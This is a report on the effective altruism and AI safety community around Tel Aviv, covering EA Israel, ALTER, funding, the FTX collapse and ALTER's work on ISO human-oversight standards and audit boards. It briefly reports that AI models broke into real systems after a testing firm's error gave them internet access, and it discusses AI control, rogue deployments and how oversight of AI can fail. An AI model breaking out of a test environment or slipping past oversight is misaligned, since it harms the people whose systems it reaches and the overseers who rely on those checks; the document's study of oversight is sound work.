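# EA Israel, ALTER and the AI safety community around Tel Aviv

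## How the community formed, up to October 2023

The effective altruism and AI safety community in Israel is a small network of nonprofits, study groups and researchers, most of them in or near Tel Aviv. Its two main organisations are EA Israel, a registered nonprofit that offers courses, career advice and events, and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research and advocacy organisation that David Manheim began setting up in 2021. Nearly all published figures about each organisation come from its own reports to supporters.

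Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members mostly focus on global health, farm animal welfare, and risks that could kill very large numbers of people, including AI. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is hard because a system optimises the objective its designers wrote down, and designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. The related field of AI security covers protecting AI models and their infrastructure from theft and attack, and measuring what models can do in cyberattacks.

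### From meetups to a funded nonprofit

People in Israel were discussing the dangers of advanced AI well before either organisation existed. Joshua Fox lectured on the subject around 2010 to 2012 to make it socially acceptable. Fox (2016) recalled in *Talk on AI X-risk at Generalist Engineer* that it was then "a weird idea at the fringe of ideaspace". The people most likely to be interested were readers of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. In April 2012 one of them proposed an evening at a Tel Aviv café and promised to sit there for two hours whether or not anyone else came. *Meetup : Tel Aviv, Israel* (2012), the notice for the evening, mentions that the city had no ongoing meetings.

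Regular meetings took another year. LessWrong Israel's *Israel LW meetup* (2013) credits the "reboot" of the group to Gal Hochberg and an organiser from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs reasoning workshops. By May 2015, according to LessWrong Israel's *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2015), members met every two weeks at Google's Tel Aviv offices, alternating between lectures and games. The meetings also came to cover effective altruism. In July 2016, LessWrong Tel Aviv (2016) advertised a talk by a speaker from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. According to LessWrong Israel's page, a separate EA group later formed in the same building. The two groups also held a joint introduction to AI risk by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician then associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. EA Israel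 advertised the event as needing no prior knowledge.

*EA Israel Community Survey* (Kadosh, Raveh and colleagues, 2021) dates the start of the EA group to the last quarter of 2018. For a long time its organisers did not know whether it would last more than a few months. One of them explained, in a comment on EA Israel's 2020 strategy, that this changed when the Centre for Effective Altruism, the British charity that supports local groups, gave a grant that let Gidi Kadosh work on the group part time. At that point a volunteer board of seven made the decisions.

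According to the same discussion, Israelis start university at 21 or later, after military service, and are more focused on careers by then, which made it harder to start the student societies that bring people into EA in other countries. Newcomers also complained that the group was "only talking". EA Israel at first did only community building, but it later began offering people projects, reasoning that a project with a small direct effect could still be worthwhile if it attracted a capable volunteer.

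The group registered as a nonprofit in the third quarter of 2020. By spring 2021 EA Israel counted about 35 active volunteers and 131 people in regular activities, and it had set up a practical ethics course at Tel Aviv University that enrolled forty students in its first semester there. Respondents to a late-2020 survey by Kadosh and colleagues were mostly in science and technology, mostly in central Israel, typically in their late twenties, and about 60% men. Only 73 of somewhere between 1,300 and 2,100 followers answered, and the survey carries a disclaimer against treating them as representative. Still, about half of those 73 had first heard of effective altruism through EA Israel, which suggests that the group was introducing new people to the idea as well as gathering those who had already read about it on English-language websites.

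EA Israel began changing from a volunteer group into a funded nonprofit in mid-2021, and the change continued through 2022. EA Israel (2023) reported that it started 2022 with two part-time staff and ended the year with a team of seven, while the community doubled to about 80 volunteers and 100 highly engaged members. The volunteer figure is reasonably consistent with the 35 volunteers of spring 2021. The organisers judged for themselves who was "highly engaged". The two groups presumably overlap, so their figures can't simply be added together.

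Most of the new capacity went into teaching. EA Israel helped students start groups at Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The Tel Aviv group also won a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large US funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Together the groups had 25 people in year-long introductory fellowships, with a semester of theory and then a semester setting up a project, and they reached over 120 other students through workshops and events. EA Israel also created "crash courses" of four or five meetings for young professionals, and 59 people graduated from nine of these. It moved to a new office that doubled as a coworking and small events space. At a London conference that year, EA Israel (2022) described one of its community-building models, which treats its audiences as "users" and the group as a "service provider".

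EA Israel was fairly open about the drawbacks of professionalising. Staff turnover was high. Kadosh, the first chief executive, left in October 2022 to run a start-up, and Ezra Hausdorff took over. Highly involved volunteers became a smaller share of the community, some of the projects they had led lapsed, and a monthly online discussion group stopped because its organisers had moved on.

### ALTER and the AI safety activities

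ALTER began partly in EA Israel's office. In June 2022 ALTER (2022) announced that it had incorporated as an *amutah*, the Israeli form of nonprofit, to build up academic and policy work in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks (the latter threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future). Its first money came from two EA funds. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for the start-up, and the Long-Term Future Fund covered Manheim's salary and further costs for six months. By then ALTER had hired an operations manager, Naham Shapiro, and made an offer to a mathematician to work on Kosoy's research. Shapiro worked from EA Israel's office, and Manheim came in once a week. By December 2023 ALTER's listed directors included Kadosh and Hausdorff from EA Israel, as well as Fox and Kosoy from the LessWrong years.

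This overlap probably explains why the two organisations describe the AI safety coworking day differently. EA Israel wrote that it organised the day at the community office so that people interested in the field could work together. In June 2023 ALTER (2023) said it was "collaborating with EA Israel" to host weekly sessions, and six months later it called the day one "which ALTER encouraged". These accounts are compatible, because EA Israel had the room and the staff, and ALTER had the interest in AI safety. Participants brought their own work or reading and spent the day near others who cared about the same problem, which had some value in a country where few people worked on AI safety professionally. ALTER judged the coworking day and the reading group successful. Its strongest evidence was that several members had applied for outside funding to continue and at least one had received it.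 By then the war had put the sessions on hold.

A community member ran the reading group, which met regularly and entered two AI safety hackathons. Based on the description in EA Israel's report, it appears to be the same group as Mentaleap, which launched in 2022 to study the inner workings of neural networks.

Newcomers could take AGI Safety Fundamentals, an international course in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can. ALTER helped to start one round of the course in Israel and in June 2023 was planning a second for later that year. When Yudkowsky, who had become one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, visited Israel, ALTER hosted a closed question-and-answer session with him for 20 people in the country who worked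 on AI safety or were thinking of contributing to it. A larger LessWrong meetup followed.

### The AI Safety Israel Conference

ALTER's most public effort in this period was the AI Safety Israel Conference, held on 19 and 20 October 2022 in Haifa, about an hour up the coast from Tel Aviv. The first day was at the Technion and the second at the University of Haifa. ALTER partnered with the Center for Humanities and AI, which the two universities run jointly. The conference's *Meet the organizing committee* (2022) lists two organisers, Manheim and the philosopher Erez Firt, the centre's academic director.

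The conference was meant to recruit people into AI safety. ALTER's *Announcing AISIC 2022* (2022) states that the main audience was people who would otherwise work on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), and that the conference was not a venue for new AI safety results. ALTER wanted to create a community of interest in Israel and then connect the keener attendees with work abroad.

The organisers defined the subject broadly for this audience. The home page, AI Safety Israel Conference (2022), lists misspecified objectives, human biases and failures at critical moments before mentioning that more powerful systems might cause global catastrophes. The talks were similarly broad. According to AI Safety Israel Conference's *Program* (2022), the first day opened with Veronika Bogina and Avital Shulner-Tal of the University of Haifa on teaching software developers about fairness, accountability,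 transparency and ethics. Sarah Keren of the Technion spoke on how collaboration makes groups of AI agents more resilient, and Avi Rosenfeld of the Jerusalem College of Technology on measuring how explainable a system is. Yotam Amitai, a junior researcher at the Technion, spoke on comparing agents by summarising where their policies disagree. Only one talk that day, an introduction by Fazl Barez, had "alignment" in its title.

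The better-known speakers came on the second day. Tomer Simon, chief scientist of Microsoft's Israeli research and development centre, presented the company's approach to responsible AI. Stuart Armstrong had worked on AI risk for over a decade, much of that time on how to map humanity's only partly defined values into an AI system's goals, and had recently co-founded the company Aligned AI to apply that research. The main draw was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, which is used at 1,500 universities according to AI Safety Israel Conference's *Meet the Speakers* (2022). Russell gave a keynote and closed the conference in conversation with Yoav Shoham, a Stanford emeritus professor and co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Russell's standing mattered for the plan because capabilities researchers would find it harder to ignore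 him than a nonprofit founded the year before.

In January 2023 ALTER called the conference successful and said it had identified a number of people in Israel who were working on AI safety or interested in it. In June ALTER added that it had raised the field's profile. Neither update includes an attendance figure or the number of people who changed what they worked on.

The best outside evidence about the conference comes from one attendee, Ram Rachum, an independent researcher who studied how groups of learning agents learn to cooperate. In *Research update*, Rachum (2022) describes taking the train up from Tel Aviv and presenting a poster to a few dozen people, including Russell. Adi Simhi won the prize for best poster, and Rachum won the prize for outstanding poster. Rachum also made contacts to follow up with, including Keren and Barez. The following May, ALTER agreed to fund six months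 of Rachum's research under a fellowship that ALTER says it filled through the conference.

The conference led to funding for at least one researcher. But Rachum (2023), in *Research update*, mentions having looked for a sponsor for a year, so the search began before the conference, which was Rachum's second AI safety event. The conference connected someone who was already entering the field, which is useful but different from persuading a capabilities researcher to switch to safety. Others may have changed course without writing about it.

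### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, three weeks after the conference. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the largest donors to EA causes, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had made grants to both Israeli organisations. The bankruptcy made their funding uncertain, and the effect on each depended largely on whether it had already received the money.

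EA Israel had never received the money, so it faced no demand to return any. It had signed a contract with LEAD, an Israeli nonprofit that trains social leaders, for two programmes to help people launch new projects. EA Israel froze the plan and described the result as a missed opportunity with no serious repercussions. It kept a low profile in the press until the story died down, reactivated its board and paid more attention to its financial reserves.

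ALTER was in a worse position because it was holding money from the Future Fund, which had granted it most of its operating budget for 18 months and separate money for the mathematician. After the bankruptcy, ALTER stopped using the grant and moved it to a separate account, in case it could go towards restitution for the people FTX had defrauded. Because of the FTX grant, ALTER's bank then barred it from receiving money from any international organisation, which cut it off from grants unrelated to FTX. EA Israel stood by as a possible lender. ALTER's expected runway shrank by a year, to the end of 2023, assuming it could collect what other funders had promised. By June 2023, ALTER described the banking problem as largely resolved.

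In December 2023 ALTER reported a settlement with the FTX estate under which it returned all unspent funds. It had spent or committed roughly a third of the initial grant before the bankruptcy. The EA Forum entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, which Manheim last edited in May 2024, puts the Future Fund's total funding for ALTER at $320,000. If the one-third share applies to the full amount, ALTER kept a little over $100,000 and returned a little over $210,000.

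Apart from FTX money, ALTER's awards come to about $890,000, made up of $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a US grant-maker, $316,900 from another programme, Lightspeed Grants, and over $150,000 from the EA movement's own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced an award of $339,900 to ALTER in 2023, but this included the Lightspeed grant, and ALTER explained that only the remaining $23,000 was extra. The EA Forum entry is consistent with this, as its figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $400,000 as of July 2022 to $423,000.

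ALTER could not spend all its funding as it liked, because the Lightspeed money was for mathematical alignment research. ALTER was considering directing part of that money to a separate project in the United States. At the end of 2023, ALTER had enough cash for core operations until the end of 2024, but none for new projects outside the mathematical research.

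## Local activity and technology-sector interest since the war began

The war that followed Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 stopped the AI safety group's regular meetings. At the end of that year ALTER blamed "current logistical issues and the war" for the pause in both the coworking day and the reading group. A year later ALTER reported only that there was "discussion of restarting" the coworking days, and did not mention the reading group. There is no public report that the coworking day resumed, though it may have done so informally, since it needs only a room and a WhatsApp message. Mentaleap, probably the same reading group, still existed in December 2025, when Itay Yona represented it at a conference in Tel Aviv.

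ALTER kept mentoring individuals through 2024 but described the work as slow, partly because of the war and partly because it had no money to support promising researchers directly. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had told ALTER that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER thought this was a misunderstanding, as nearly all its policy work is international. But the objection applies to its community building, because its talent development is mostly domestic.

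### EA Israel's turn towards AI security

At the end of 2023, EA Israel and members of the AI safety group were considering an education project on cybersecurity and AI safety. Funding for a similar project arrived in May 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended $139,228 for a pilot programme under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, according to its *Effective Altruism Israel Information Security Talent Development*. The grant was equal to about 63% of EA Israel's annual budget in 2026.

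Open Philanthropy's public entry for the grant doesn't explain the reasoning. The general argument for this kind of work is that an AI company can only enforce safeguards on a model while it controls the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards or remove them with further training. AI companies therefore need people who can keep out skilled attackers, and people who understand hacking well enough to judge how dangerous a model's own hacking abilities are.

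In a 2026 funding request, EA Israel said the country has "an exceptional concentration of talent in AI, biotech, and cybersecurity" and argued that too little of it goes towards the world's most pressing problems. If that is right, redirecting an experienced security engineer to AI safety should be quicker than training a researcher from scratch. But these specialists may not be willing to change fields, especially when commercial security companies want them too.

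In December 2024 ALTER welcomed the pilot programme and hoped to help "the participants" find useful careers, so by then the programme had participants or expected them soon. Neither EA Israel nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published how many people took part, what they learned or where they went to work afterwards. This makes it hard to tell what the pilot did or whether it worked.

By December 2025, the director of Heron AI Security was Ezra Hausdorff, EA Israel's second chief executive. Heron works on the same subject as the pilot and in the same city, so it may well have grown out of the pilot, but no public document confirms this.

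Heron also recruits the kind of people the pilot was meant for. The listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, which had a deadline in December 2025, describes a four-month, mostly remote programme for experienced cybersecurity professionals. Fellows work in small teams with expert advisers for 8 to 30 hours a week and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. They need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography, but no experience with AI. Heron's application form says the fellowship is powered by Apart Research, which is known for its AI safety hackathons.

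The fellowship offers coworking hubs in London, San Francisco and Tel Aviv. The Tel Aviv hub is the only sign of AI safety coworking in the city since the war began, and it is separate from the old coworking day.

### The Impact Summit and EA Israel's finances

General effective altruism activity recovered more visibly. In January 2026 EA Israel held its first national Impact Summit, a conference for newcomers and existing members. It paid for the event from its operating budget and ticket sales after a funder rejected its grant application, a decision EA Israel attributes to the security situation. EA Israel counted 220 attendees, half of them new or relatively new to EA, and 23 partner organisations. More than three-quarters of attendees came through its WhatsApp groups, newsletter and personal referrals. After Mako, a large Israeli news outlet, published an article about the event, the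 government's Israel Innovation Authority contacted EA Israel and gave a keynote address.

Afterwards, 51 people answered EA Israel's survey, a response rate of 23%. They rated their likelihood of recommending the summit at 8.1 out of 10. At least one strong connection was reported by 76.5%, and 55.1% expected the summit to affect their career path. The last figure matches 27 of 49 people, so two respondents presumably skipped that question.

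The answers of the other 171 attendees are unknown. If none of them expected a career effect, the true share was 12%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. It was probably below 55%, because people who benefit from an event are more likely to fill in its survey. The survey shows that dozens of people found the day worthwhile and that the food ran out at lunch, but not how many people will change careers or how many would have done so without the event.

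EA Israel aims to have at least 200 attendees at its next summit. It hopes that within a year one or two of them, about 1% at most, will have started a new role, an organisation or a degree in a priority area, with the summit as a meaningful factor. It hopes another five to ten will have taken smaller steps, such as finishing a course or applying for a job.

The early results from 2026 are on roughly that scale. A computer science engineer switched to sustainable development and was admitted to a relevant master's programme. A class-action lawyer who first heard about biosecurity at the summit is now working with ALTER on the case for regulating synthetic biology in Israel. Two newcomers joined EA Israel's career programme, one member began volunteering on a model of where disease-carrying mosquitoes live, and a researcher started looking into women's health as a possible EA cause. None of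 these outcomes involves AI safety, although EA Israel regards it as one of the fields where Israeli talent could matter most. The partnerships that followed were also mainly about biosecurity and international development, but one partner applied for grants to steer semiconductor and quantum engineers towards EA's priority problems, which might include AI.

The summit cost $12,200, or $7,800 after ticket sales and sponsorship. EA Israel puts the net cost at about $34 per attendee, excluding staff time, which came to about one full-time person for four months. EA Israel's annual budget is about $220,000 for 2.3 full-time equivalents, or roughly $96,000 per full-time post. Four months of one post would therefore add about $32,000 and bring the cost close to $180 per attendee. This estimate is crude because the budget covers more than salaries.

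Those 2.3 posts also have to cover a career fellowship, one-to-one advice, a job board and support for new projects. At the end of 2022 EA Israel had a team of seven, some of whom may have worked part time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Grant Program provides nearly all of the current budget, so a single funding decision in Britain could end most of the paid work. It isn't publicly clear who leads EA Israel now. Its 2026 funding request doesn't name a chief executive, and Hausdorff has had the post at Heron since at least December 2025.

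EA Israel wants to hold a second summit in 2027 and asked for $20,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Almost half of the money would go on catering, and about a quarter on hiring an event manager for four months, up from three days in 2026. The request had no bids in June 2026. By July Gidon Kadosh, presumably the Kadosh who was EA Israel's first chief executive, had warmly endorsed it, but it still had no money. There has been no public news since then about whether anyone funded it.

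### Interest from the technology sector

A month before the summit, on 10 December 2025, Heron and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grant-maker, ran the Tel Aviv AI Security Forum at Tel Aviv University during the Cyber Week conference. Hausdorff was one of four organisers. The event had a much narrower subject than the summit but was similar in size. The AI Security Forum described it as an event for about 200 people, though this may be the planned size rather than a count. The 20 listed speakers included staff from Meta, Nvidia and several security start-ups, researchers from three Israeli universities, and two investors.

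Most of the forum's themes concerned security, such as attacks on AI systems and risks to the AI supply chain. One theme, AI control, is closer to alignment. Researchers in this area try to stop a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, much as a company limits the damage a dishonest employee could do. Security specialists already think in these terms, so control is a plausible route from security to alignment. Two of the eleven Tel Aviv sessions announced in an earlier AI Security Forum programme were on problems of this kind. Julian Stastny of Redwood Research was to speak on preventing rogue deployments inside AI companies, and Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute on loss of control. Neither is on the December list of speakers, but the line-up had changed a great deal by then.

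The 200 people at the forum are a small part of Israel's AI workforce. GenAI Israel, a nonprofit community for people who build software with generative AI, claims over 7,000 practitioners. But much of its activity is in WhatsApp groups, and joining one takes far less effort than spending a day at a conference, so comparing events is fairer. GenAI Israel's page shows about 140 guests for a Tel Aviv meetup on AI and cybersecurity, fewer than the forum drew. The AI safety community can attract a large audience when the topic is security, though it reaches far fewer people than GenAI Israel.

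Irregular is the clearest example of commercial demand for this kind of work. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, previously known mainly for success in international debating competitions, founded the company to test how AI models behave in extreme scenarios. AI companies let their models attempt attacks inside Irregular's closed test environment to find out what they can do. In 2025 the company announced an $80 million funding round led by Sequoia Capital, more than 360 times EA Israel's current annual budget. According to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), Irregular had 50 employees by September 2026 and had added Google and OpenAI to its clients.

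That summer Irregular became notorious when models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems after an error in its test set-up gave them internet access, as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). This does not seem to have deterred investors. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) names Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital as the leaders of a new funding round. The round was not final on 23 September, and apparently no one had publicly announced its completion by early December.

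Irregular's work overlaps with AI safety. Nevo told Globes that the company helps governments keep humans in control of models that behave unpredictably. Irregular also has some contact with the effective altruism movement. Nevo spoke at the December forum, and the movement's international job board has listed Irregular vacancies in Tel Aviv. These contacts suggest that people in EA consider the work valuable, but they are not evidence that EA Israel helped create the company or that its founders came from the community.

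Safe Superintelligence's stated goal is much closer to alignment. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who grew up in Jerusalem, launched the company with two colleagues in June 2024 to build an AI system that is smarter than humans and safe. They chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv for its offices because they had "deep roots and the ability to recruit top technical talent" there, according to All Israel News' *Co-founder of company behind ChatGPT in Israel to recruit talent*. But the founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so a researcher who joins the Tel Aviv office may work on either capabilities or safety.

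In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which expected the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), from late August, puts the total raised at $7 billion and suggests that a first product could be near. No launch seems to have followed by early December. Public reports don't make clear how many people work in the Tel Aviv office or what they work on, and the office has no known connection to EA Israel or ALTER.

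The largest AI companies have mostly come to Israel to find customers. i24NEWS's *OpenAI expands to Israel* (2026) describes OpenAI's first hires there, in July 2026, as commercial staff rather than researchers. Globes' *AI giants establish Israeli presence* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all trying to sell to banks, health funds, government ministries and the defence establishment. These sales efforts may create more AI jobs in Tel Aviv, but they do not reflect interest in alignment.

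Yonatan Mandelbaum, a partner at the venture capital firm TLV Partners who also spoke at the forum, is more optimistic about safety. In CTech's *Mapping the leading Israeli talent shaping the next era of AI*, Mandelbaum names security and computer vision as the two areas of AI where Israel is at the frontier, and calls AI safety a growing "cousin" of AI security. Mandelbaum's examples are Irregular and Attestable, whose chief executive also spoke at the forum. Both work with the leading AI companies, so Mandelbaum has reason to think there is a market for safety. But companies mostly pay to have their models tested and protected, so that market may do little for the more theoretical parts of alignment, which have no obvious customer.

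Foreign philanthropy has also funded AI security. Coefficient Giving, which funded EA Israel's pilot before changing its name, has set up a 12-week AI security incubator that gives projects up to $50,000. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists it in London, San Francisco, Washington and Tel Aviv, with a remote option. Abbey Chaver, an associate programme officer at Coefficient Giving, spoke at the December forum, so the funder has kept some contact with the Tel Aviv community since the pilot. It is not yet known whether any Israeli projects have taken part in the incubator.

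## ALTER's policy work, 2023 to 2026

ALTER is based in Israel, but most of its policy work concerns rules written elsewhere. In 2024 it attended several meetings of the science and technology committee in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and met some of the key people there. But it judged Israeli AI regulation "unlikely to be directly impactful" and planned only to watch for opportunities. It didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that most of the companies training the most powerful models are in the United States and China, and Israel has little leverage over them.

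A small organisation can contribute more easily to international technical standards, because individual experts help to draft them. In 2024 Manheim became a co-author of a standard on human oversight of AI at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are usually not legally binding, but Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that customers often write them into contracts, which makes compliance normal, and that regulators often adopt or adapt them later. Courts can also give them force, because many legal rules require organisations to follow "best practice" without defining it. ALTER argues that in those cases a published standard sets the minimum.

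The standard's wording matters even though nobody has to follow the standard. Suppose a hospital's AI system injures a patient, and a court has to decide whether the hospital supervised the system properly. If a recognised standard lists checks that the hospital skipped, the hospital's lawyers will have to explain why. If the standard is weak, the hospital could defend itself by showing that it complied.

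In mid-2025 ALTER claimed that this was "particularly critical" for the EU's AI Act, where it said ISO standards would set the meaning of terms like "human oversight". This overstates ISO's role. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that the European Commission gave the job of writing the Act's standards to two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Under the Act, a company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but an ISO standard doesn't bring that benefit by itself.

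The European bodies are also writing their own text on human oversight as part of a European standard. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers it in a separate third part, while VDE, a German technology association, places it in the first part with logging and transparency. The drafters may have moved it between the two.

ISO could still influence that standard, since European bodies can adopt or borrow from ISO texts. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) expect both ISO and CEN/CENELEC to work out what meaningful oversight is, which describes the position more accurately than ALTER's update did.

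### The progress of ISO/IEC 42105

Manheim is helping to write ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. The committee in charge began voting on a first full draft on 20 December 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). The next version went out to national standards bodies on 24 November 2025, and the German body took public comments until 16 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

ALTER hoped to use this stage to push for small wording changes that would make the oversight requirements clearer. It explained that the standard could go straight to publication after the vote, but that technical changes might require another vote on a final draft. The standard had reached the final draft stage by summer 2026, so the drafters probably did make technical changes. ALTER hasn't said whether they accepted its suggestions. ISO aimed to publish the standard in late 2026, and it isn't clear whether it had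 done so by early December.

ALTER has acknowledged that the process of developing the standard is very slow, that AI risks may be outpacing it and that the standard will not be binding. It wants an international text that makes clear that a company can't satisfy the need for oversight just by putting someone notionally "in the loop". ALTER has also contributed to two other ISO documents, one on the limits of reliability testing and one on the risks of generative AI. It wants the latter to include loss of control and bioterrorism among the risks to consider.

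### Oversight and control

Manheim wrote *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* with Aidan Homewood, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, to influence the ISO discussions. They argue that people use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably and so claim protection they don't have. They define control as shaping or stopping a system's actions beforehand or as they happen, for example with programmed limits or a person who approves each output. Oversight means governing the system through policy, or reviewing what it has done. It also includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. Oversight can reveal a problem or give a company a reason to be careful, but preventing a harm always takes some form of control.

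Control requires either that the designers specify in advance what the system may do, or that a person can judge its actions in time. A car's fuel injection is too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to build in the limits. An AI system that rewrites parts of a large program is harder to control, because even the program's developers often don't understand the effects of a change. They can run tests, but watching the changes as they happen achieves little. Oversight depends above all on detecting failures, which requires understanding the system.

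Manheim and Homewood use a self-driving car to show how these conditions can fail. The designers assume that a passenger will take over if rain reduces the car's visibility or a sensor breaks. If someone then uses the car to transport children, the same software may still detect the fault, but nobody on board can take over. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions has a similar weakness if it is making deliveries, because there may be nobody inside to notice that it has stopped.

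Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If supervision covers 90% of the places where failures occur, detects 80% of the failures there and fixes half of those, it fixes 36% of all failures. In the car example, coverage and detection could both be 100%, but the children can't fix anything, so the result is zero.

Manheim and Homewood want developers to document, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, what the humans do, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. For the car, the conditions would include a capable driver, and the new use should prompt a review. They also grade companies on five levels. Teams at the lowest level haven't defined their risks, and any controls only give false assurance. Teams at the highest level publish their risks and safeguards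 before using a system, even internally, and keep watching for new risks.

Manheim put the argument more bluntly in *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*. When a reader asked whether the point was that companies catch bad behaviour only after it happens, Manheim replied that the problem was wider and that "basically no one" was doing sufficient oversight for almost any use of AI. That is a judgement, since the paper reviews literature and doesn't survey systems in use. A company that disagrees could respond by publishing the documentation.

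One reasonable objection to the definitions is that other sources include control in oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts real-time intervention as oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a patient. The AI Act requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to override or stop a system, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes. The scope of ISO/IEC 42105 also describes human oversight as "human control and monitoring". Manheim and Homewood accept that the boundary is partly a choice. A factory's quality inspector can count as part of the production system or as an outside check on it, and they mainly want the company to explain how the inspection works. That is a good answer for a single factory, but a standard needs terms that mean the same thing to everyone who uses it.

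*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the more practical objection that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of AI agents, their ability to work on their own. Manheim and Homewood agree that supervision is sometimes unnecessary or not worth the cost, and give a text adventure game as a likely example. In such cases, they ask developers to say so openly and give their reasons. They doubt that oversight or control would be enough for autonomous systems whose risks nobody can list in advance, so spending more on supervision might not make them safe to deploy.

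### The case for an audit standards board

Even good documentation needs someone independent to check it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* is about who should set the standards for those checks. Manheim and colleagues compare an AI company that sets its own audit standards to a business that writes its own accounting rules. Outside auditors are better, but their work is credible only if their standards are, and any fixed standard soon goes out of date. ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image features in less than a year, so an audit designed for the first version would have missed much of what the later ones could do.

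They therefore propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards, as the US Financial Accounting Standards Board does for company accounts. Auditors would examine a company's training process, management and safety culture as well as the finished model, because some problems, such as tampering with the training data, may be undetectable in the model. Auditors would also report a serious failure even if the company had since fixed it. Otherwise a company could use each audit to find faults, quietly fix them and present a clean result.

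The board would be independent of any one government, but companies, auditors and regulators would need to support it. ALTER argues that AI companies would benefit from one international set of standards instead of different rules in each country. It has asked for suggestions about who might host the board, but hasn't announced a host.

A new board could add to the confusion of competing standards that Manheim and colleagues complain about. They reply that it would coordinate existing efforts and reduce bureaucracy, which is plausible only if the other bodies defer to it. They concede that a board wouldn't by itself stop the industry from capturing the process, and they leave its funding and governance for others to settle, though these details may decide whether it works. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental regulation and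 health, and concluded that audits were unlikely to make algorithms accountable unless the institutions around them were carefully designed.

Manheim's views on industry frameworks are not entirely consistent. The audit paper describes Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model as a clear attempt to sidestep regulatory scrutiny, but a few months later Manheim and Homewood based their five levels on it.

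### Did the idea reach Demis Hassabis?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed the plan.

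ALTER then wrote that language models had estimated a 40% probability that its audit paper "substantively informed" the proposal, "directly or indirectly". ALTER presented this as an example of its "likely impact", although a 40% estimate means the paper probably had no such influence. Its update doesn't name the models or include the prompts. More importantly, a language model can't determine what Hassabis read, so its estimate can be based only on how similar the ideas are and how widely they had circulated.

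The dates do fit, since Manheim and colleagues had released a first version, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), more than two years earlier. But others had made similar proposals. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommended an institution that would set standards for AI auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) discusses a common standards framework that AI executives proposed to the G7 governments in June. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found "remarkably similar prescriptions" in documents that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published within five weeks of each other.

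The proposals also differ in important ways. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* describes a body funded by AI companies and modelled on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. Hassabis's body would test models itself, while ALTER's board would mainly set standards for auditors. ALTER's board would also be international, and was partly a response to distrust of industry-led schemes. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that foreign companies have little reason to submit to a US body, a problem that an international board would help with. There is no good reason to credit ALTER with Hassabis's proposal without a citation, a meeting or a statement from someone involved.

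### Evals-Consensus

ALTER has a better documented role in Evals-Consensus, a project launched in January 2026 that tries to establish what specialists agree on about testing AI systems. Irving Torres leads the coalition behind it, and Andrea Loehr leads its systematic review of existing research. Manheim helped with methods, contacts and fundraising, on a secondment that took up much of Manheim's working time.

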